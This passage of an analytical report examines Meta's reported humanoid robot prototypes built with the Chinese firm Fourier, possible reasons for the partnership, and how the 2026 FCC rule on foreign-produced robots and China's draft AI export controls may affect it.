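| Meta is hiring robotics staff in Shanghai and Shenzhen | Public job advertisements |
| Fourier's low costs and rehabilitation experience attracted Meta | Commentators |

The insiders' account is still probably right in outline. Meta had a chance to dispute it but instead explained why it needed foreign parts, and neither company seems to have denied any of the details since. But people inside a project often want it to sound impressive, and "about three months" depends on when the count starts, for example whether it includes the planning before Miller's trip.

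### Max 2 and Meta's plans for the home

Work on a second prototype, Max 2, reportedly began in September. It is meant to have a redesigned torso, more capable hands, a projector and extra sensors for going up and down stairs.

Judging by its sensors, Max probably could not manage stairs reliably. A walking robot must detect the height and edge of each step before it puts a foot down, and its own arms or torso can block the head camera's view of the next step. Stairs are also a particularly bad place for a robot to fall. 钛媒体's *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”* says only that the projector will display visual content. It could perhaps show a recipe on a kitchen worktop.

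Inside Meta, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth has described humanoids as the "physical embodiment" of Muse, the company's AI agent for consumers, according to 钛媒体. Muse would work out what somebody wants, and the robot would do it. This arrangement, with Meta providing the brain, is close to the division between brain and body that Gu proposed in 2023.

Insiders said the eventual goal is a robot that ordinary people can buy, though Meta has set no launch date. TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China's Fourier* (2026) also describes the prototypes as a step towards a consumer robot. Meta's spokesperson ruled out selling the current prototypes, but did not rule out selling a later robot.

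At about the same time, on 1 May 2026, Meta completed its purchase of Assured Robot Intelligence, a start-up that develops AI models to help robots understand and predict human behaviour. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026) reported that the team would join Meta's AI research division and work closely with its Robotics Studio. If Max took three months and was ready for the August summit, work on it also began in about May. Meta may have wanted a robot on which the new team could test its models.

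### Why Meta might have chosen Fourier

The best-supported reason is that Fourier already had robots to modify. Fourier's first humanoid took three years to walk without a tether. Nobody could repeat all that work in three months, so Meta needed a partner with working legs, arms and control software. The changes that insiders described also fit the modification of an existing robot. A designer would alter the screen, cameras and proportions to give the robot a new character, but the actuators would be much harder to replace.

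Meta itself gave a second reason, which is that some parts are hard to get in the United States. A humanoid needs dozens of motors, gear sets and sensors in unusual sizes. If a wrist motor turns out to be too weak, a supplier near Shanghai may be able to send another to the engineers there within days, whereas a shipment across the Pacific could hold up the whole robot. In a three-month project, a few such delays would be serious.

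Both reasons would apply equally to some of Fourier's rivals. AgiBot is also in Shanghai, and both AgiBot and Unitree ship far more humanoids than Fourier. Nvidia chose Unitree for its research humanoid, the H2 Plus. Meta does not seem to have explained why it preferred Fourier to either company.

Lucia suggests that Fourier's experience with patients and its work on voice, gesture and touch made it a good match. This is a reasonable inference from the similarity between Meta's requirements and Fourier's products. The GR-3 can already find and follow a speaker's face, so Fourier's engineers had worked on much of what Meta wanted. The hospital robots themselves are less likely to have mattered much, because a machine that guides a stroke patient's arm doesn't need to recognise gestures from a distance.

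It is harder to judge whether Meta chose Fourier for its speed. The project reportedly took three months, which Meta would only have known afterwards. Meta could have chosen Fourier because it promised to be quick, but there is no evidence of such a promise.

Chen Jing, a vice-president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Liu and Tao of the state-run Global Times that Fourier's products cost much less than American ones and that the company had proven expertise in mass production. Chen added that these advantages would explain the partnership only if the report was accurate.

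Low cost is a weak explanation for why Meta worked with Fourier on a prototype. According to PhoneArena, Meta plans to spend billions of dollars on humanoids, so saving even $100,000 on each of a few test robots would hardly matter. Cost would become important if Meta wanted to sell robots to families. Fourier's record in mass production is also modest.

Familiarity may also have influenced Meta's choice. Its researchers could see from published experiments what the GR-1's arms could do, and could reuse some of the methods. If Meta received Fourier's reported sample robots before the project began, its engineers might have chosen a robot they already knew. But the samples could have been the Max prototypes themselves, in which case they would not have affected the choice.

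Fourier may also have been more willing than its bigger rivals to rebuild a robot for another company. Making a special model interrupts production, and Fourier had fewer orders to fill than rivals with thousands, as well as more to gain from a famous partner. This is also a guess, but it would explain why Meta passed over the market leaders.

### The American rule on foreign robots

A robot like Max would be difficult to sell in the United States if Fourier made it in Shanghai. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates devices that use radio, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. New models on that list can't get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before import or sale. Models that were already authorised can stay on sale, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026).

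This restriction applies to robots made in any foreign country, whatever the company's nationality, though people often describe it as a ban on Chinese robots. An American firm that builds its humanoids in Shanghai faces the same restriction as a Chinese one.

Max clearly falls within the definition, which covers robots that move over the ground, can operate at a distance from a person, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and have sensors, a data connection and control software. The FCC's notice (2026) quotes security agencies' warning that such machines collect data that could help "malign actors to surveil Americans". A camera-equipped robot that follows people around their homes is an obvious example of what worries the agencies.

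To avoid the restriction, Meta would have to make the robot in the United States and spend more than 65% of the cost of its parts on American ones. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Suppose the parts for one robot cost $20,000:

Until the end of 2028: more than $13,000 of American parts, less than $7,000 of foreign parts

From 2029: more than $15,000 of American parts, less than $5,000 of foreign parts

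Parts from allied countries count as foreign, as the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains. A processor made in Taiwan would therefore count toward the same $7,000 as a motor made in Shanghai. The rule is awkward for a company whose spokesperson says some parts are hard to get in America.

Under the rule, an actuator sold by itself is not a covered device, so Fourier could still supply motors for a robot that Meta assembled in the United States, as long as the total value of foreign parts stayed below the limit. Fourier's engineers could also design the robot, because the 65% test does not depend on where the design work happened.

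Alternatively, Meta could ask the Department of War for an exemption, called a Conditional Approval. According to Sidley, the company would have to disclose its suppliers and ownership, state where the design and software came from, and commit to hiring and investment in American factories. Fourier's role would matter more here than under the ordinary test, where the design is irrelevant, because the department can refuse an application for a robot designed in China.

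Applications close on 1 January 2028. Meta had no launch date in late 2026 and was only on its second prototype, so it might not have a finished product to submit by then. After the deadline, Meta would have to meet the parts test or persuade the government to change the rules.

Research is much less affected. The FCC's import rules allow a company to bring in up to 4,000 unauthorised devices for testing or product development if it doesn't offer them for sale, according to a February 2026 copy of the text on CustomsMobile. That copy predates the restriction on robots, but Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots*, a consultancy's guide to the new rule, says companies may still import small batches on those terms. Meta could therefore probably bring Max to its American laboratories. It could also test the robot in Shanghai without importing it.

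The dates support this reading, since the restriction came about a month before the August summit, when work on Max must have been well advanced, and Meta still went ahead with Max 2 in September. Meta seems either to see the rule as no obstacle to research or to expect to make any final product somewhere else. The rule also doesn't affect sales outside the United States, so Fourier could in principle build a robot for Meta to sell in Europe or Asia.

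For Fourier's own humanoids, the restriction is a more immediate problem. Ma (2026) reported in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* that Unitree has warned investors that its future models may be unable to enter the American market, though its main existing products remain authorised. Fourier does not seem to have said which of its humanoids, if any, had authorisation before 28 July. If the GR-3 did, Fourier could keep selling it in America and send it certain software updates, but Sidley notes that the temporary permission for updates doesn't cover hardware changes. A successor would need its own approval. Medical devices are exempt, which should protect Fourier's rehabilitation robots but not a humanoid sold as a companion.

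### China's draft controls on AI exports

China could also restrict the partnership. Its government published draft controls on exports of AI technology in October 2026, while Max 2 was in development. If the final rules cover software that moves a robot's hands or plans its tasks, Fourier might need permission before giving it to Meta. Motors, gears and frames are not AI technology, so the controls would be much less likely to affect them.

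The effect of the controls therefore depends on who supplies Max's software. 钛媒体 says Max has a separate software platform for directing its movements but doesn't say which company wrote it. If Meta is using its own AI models and needs only a body from Fourier, the controls may hardly matter. They would matter more if Max relied on Fourier's trained models to walk and grasp, because Meta might then have to replace those models or wait for a licence.

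### Has Fourier gained a customer or trained a competitor?

So far, Fourier has gained a development partner in Meta, but there is no sign of a large order. Neither company has disclosed a price, a number of robots or the length of the agreement. Working with a company as well known as Meta may still help Fourier, which is reportedly under financial pressure, raise money or win other customers.

Meta's head of robotics products has spent nearly two months watching Fourier's engineers adapt a humanoid, and presumably now knows much more about which parts fail, which suppliers are reliable and what takes the longest. Learning this doesn't require access to Fourier's secret designs.

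Meta is also hiring people who could use this knowledge. In September it advertised for an engineer in Shanghai to develop robot suppliers, focusing on the move from prototypes to mass production. In October it advertised for a product designer in Shenzhen whose work would cover everything from the first designs to manufacturing. 凤凰网 also lists a vacancy for a technical project manager in Shenzhen. These advertisements are the best public evidence of what Meta intends, because they don't depend on anonymous sources.

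Meta's supplier engineer might help Fourier raise its output, which would be good for Fourier. Or the engineer might work directly with the firms that make Fourier's gears and sensors, and Meta would then need Fourier less with each version. The Shenzhen posts make the second possibility slightly more likely, because Meta would have less need for its own product designers in another Chinese city if it planned to leave the hardware to Fourier.

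Bosworth has described a plan that would suit Fourier better. According to PhoneArena, he told the journalist Alex Heath that he wanted Meta to develop software that other companies could license for their robots, much as Google supplies Android to phone makers. Fourier could then build robots that run Meta's software and sell them under its own name. Fourier would have a strong AI system without paying to develop one, but its competitors could license the same system. Its agreement with GigaAI carries a similar risk.

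Fourier's main protection against being replaced is its private actuator designs. If Max uses those actuators, Meta can't easily switch manufacturers without redesigning the robot's joints. Meta can afford the redesign, but it would take time. The contract could protect Fourier more strongly, for example by giving it ownership of the parts it designed for Max or the first right to manufacture a later version. Neither company has disclosed such terms.

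The American rule makes it unlikely that Fourier will build complete robots for Meta's home market, but supplying parts could still be a good business. If Meta sold 10,000 robots a year, each with $20,000 of parts, and Fourier supplied all the foreign parts allowed before 2029, its revenue from them would be less than $70 million a year, or about 500 million yuan. That is more than three times what 260 humanoids would bring in at the GR-3's unofficial price. But Fourier would be relying on a customer with strong reasons to find American replacements before the limit tightened.
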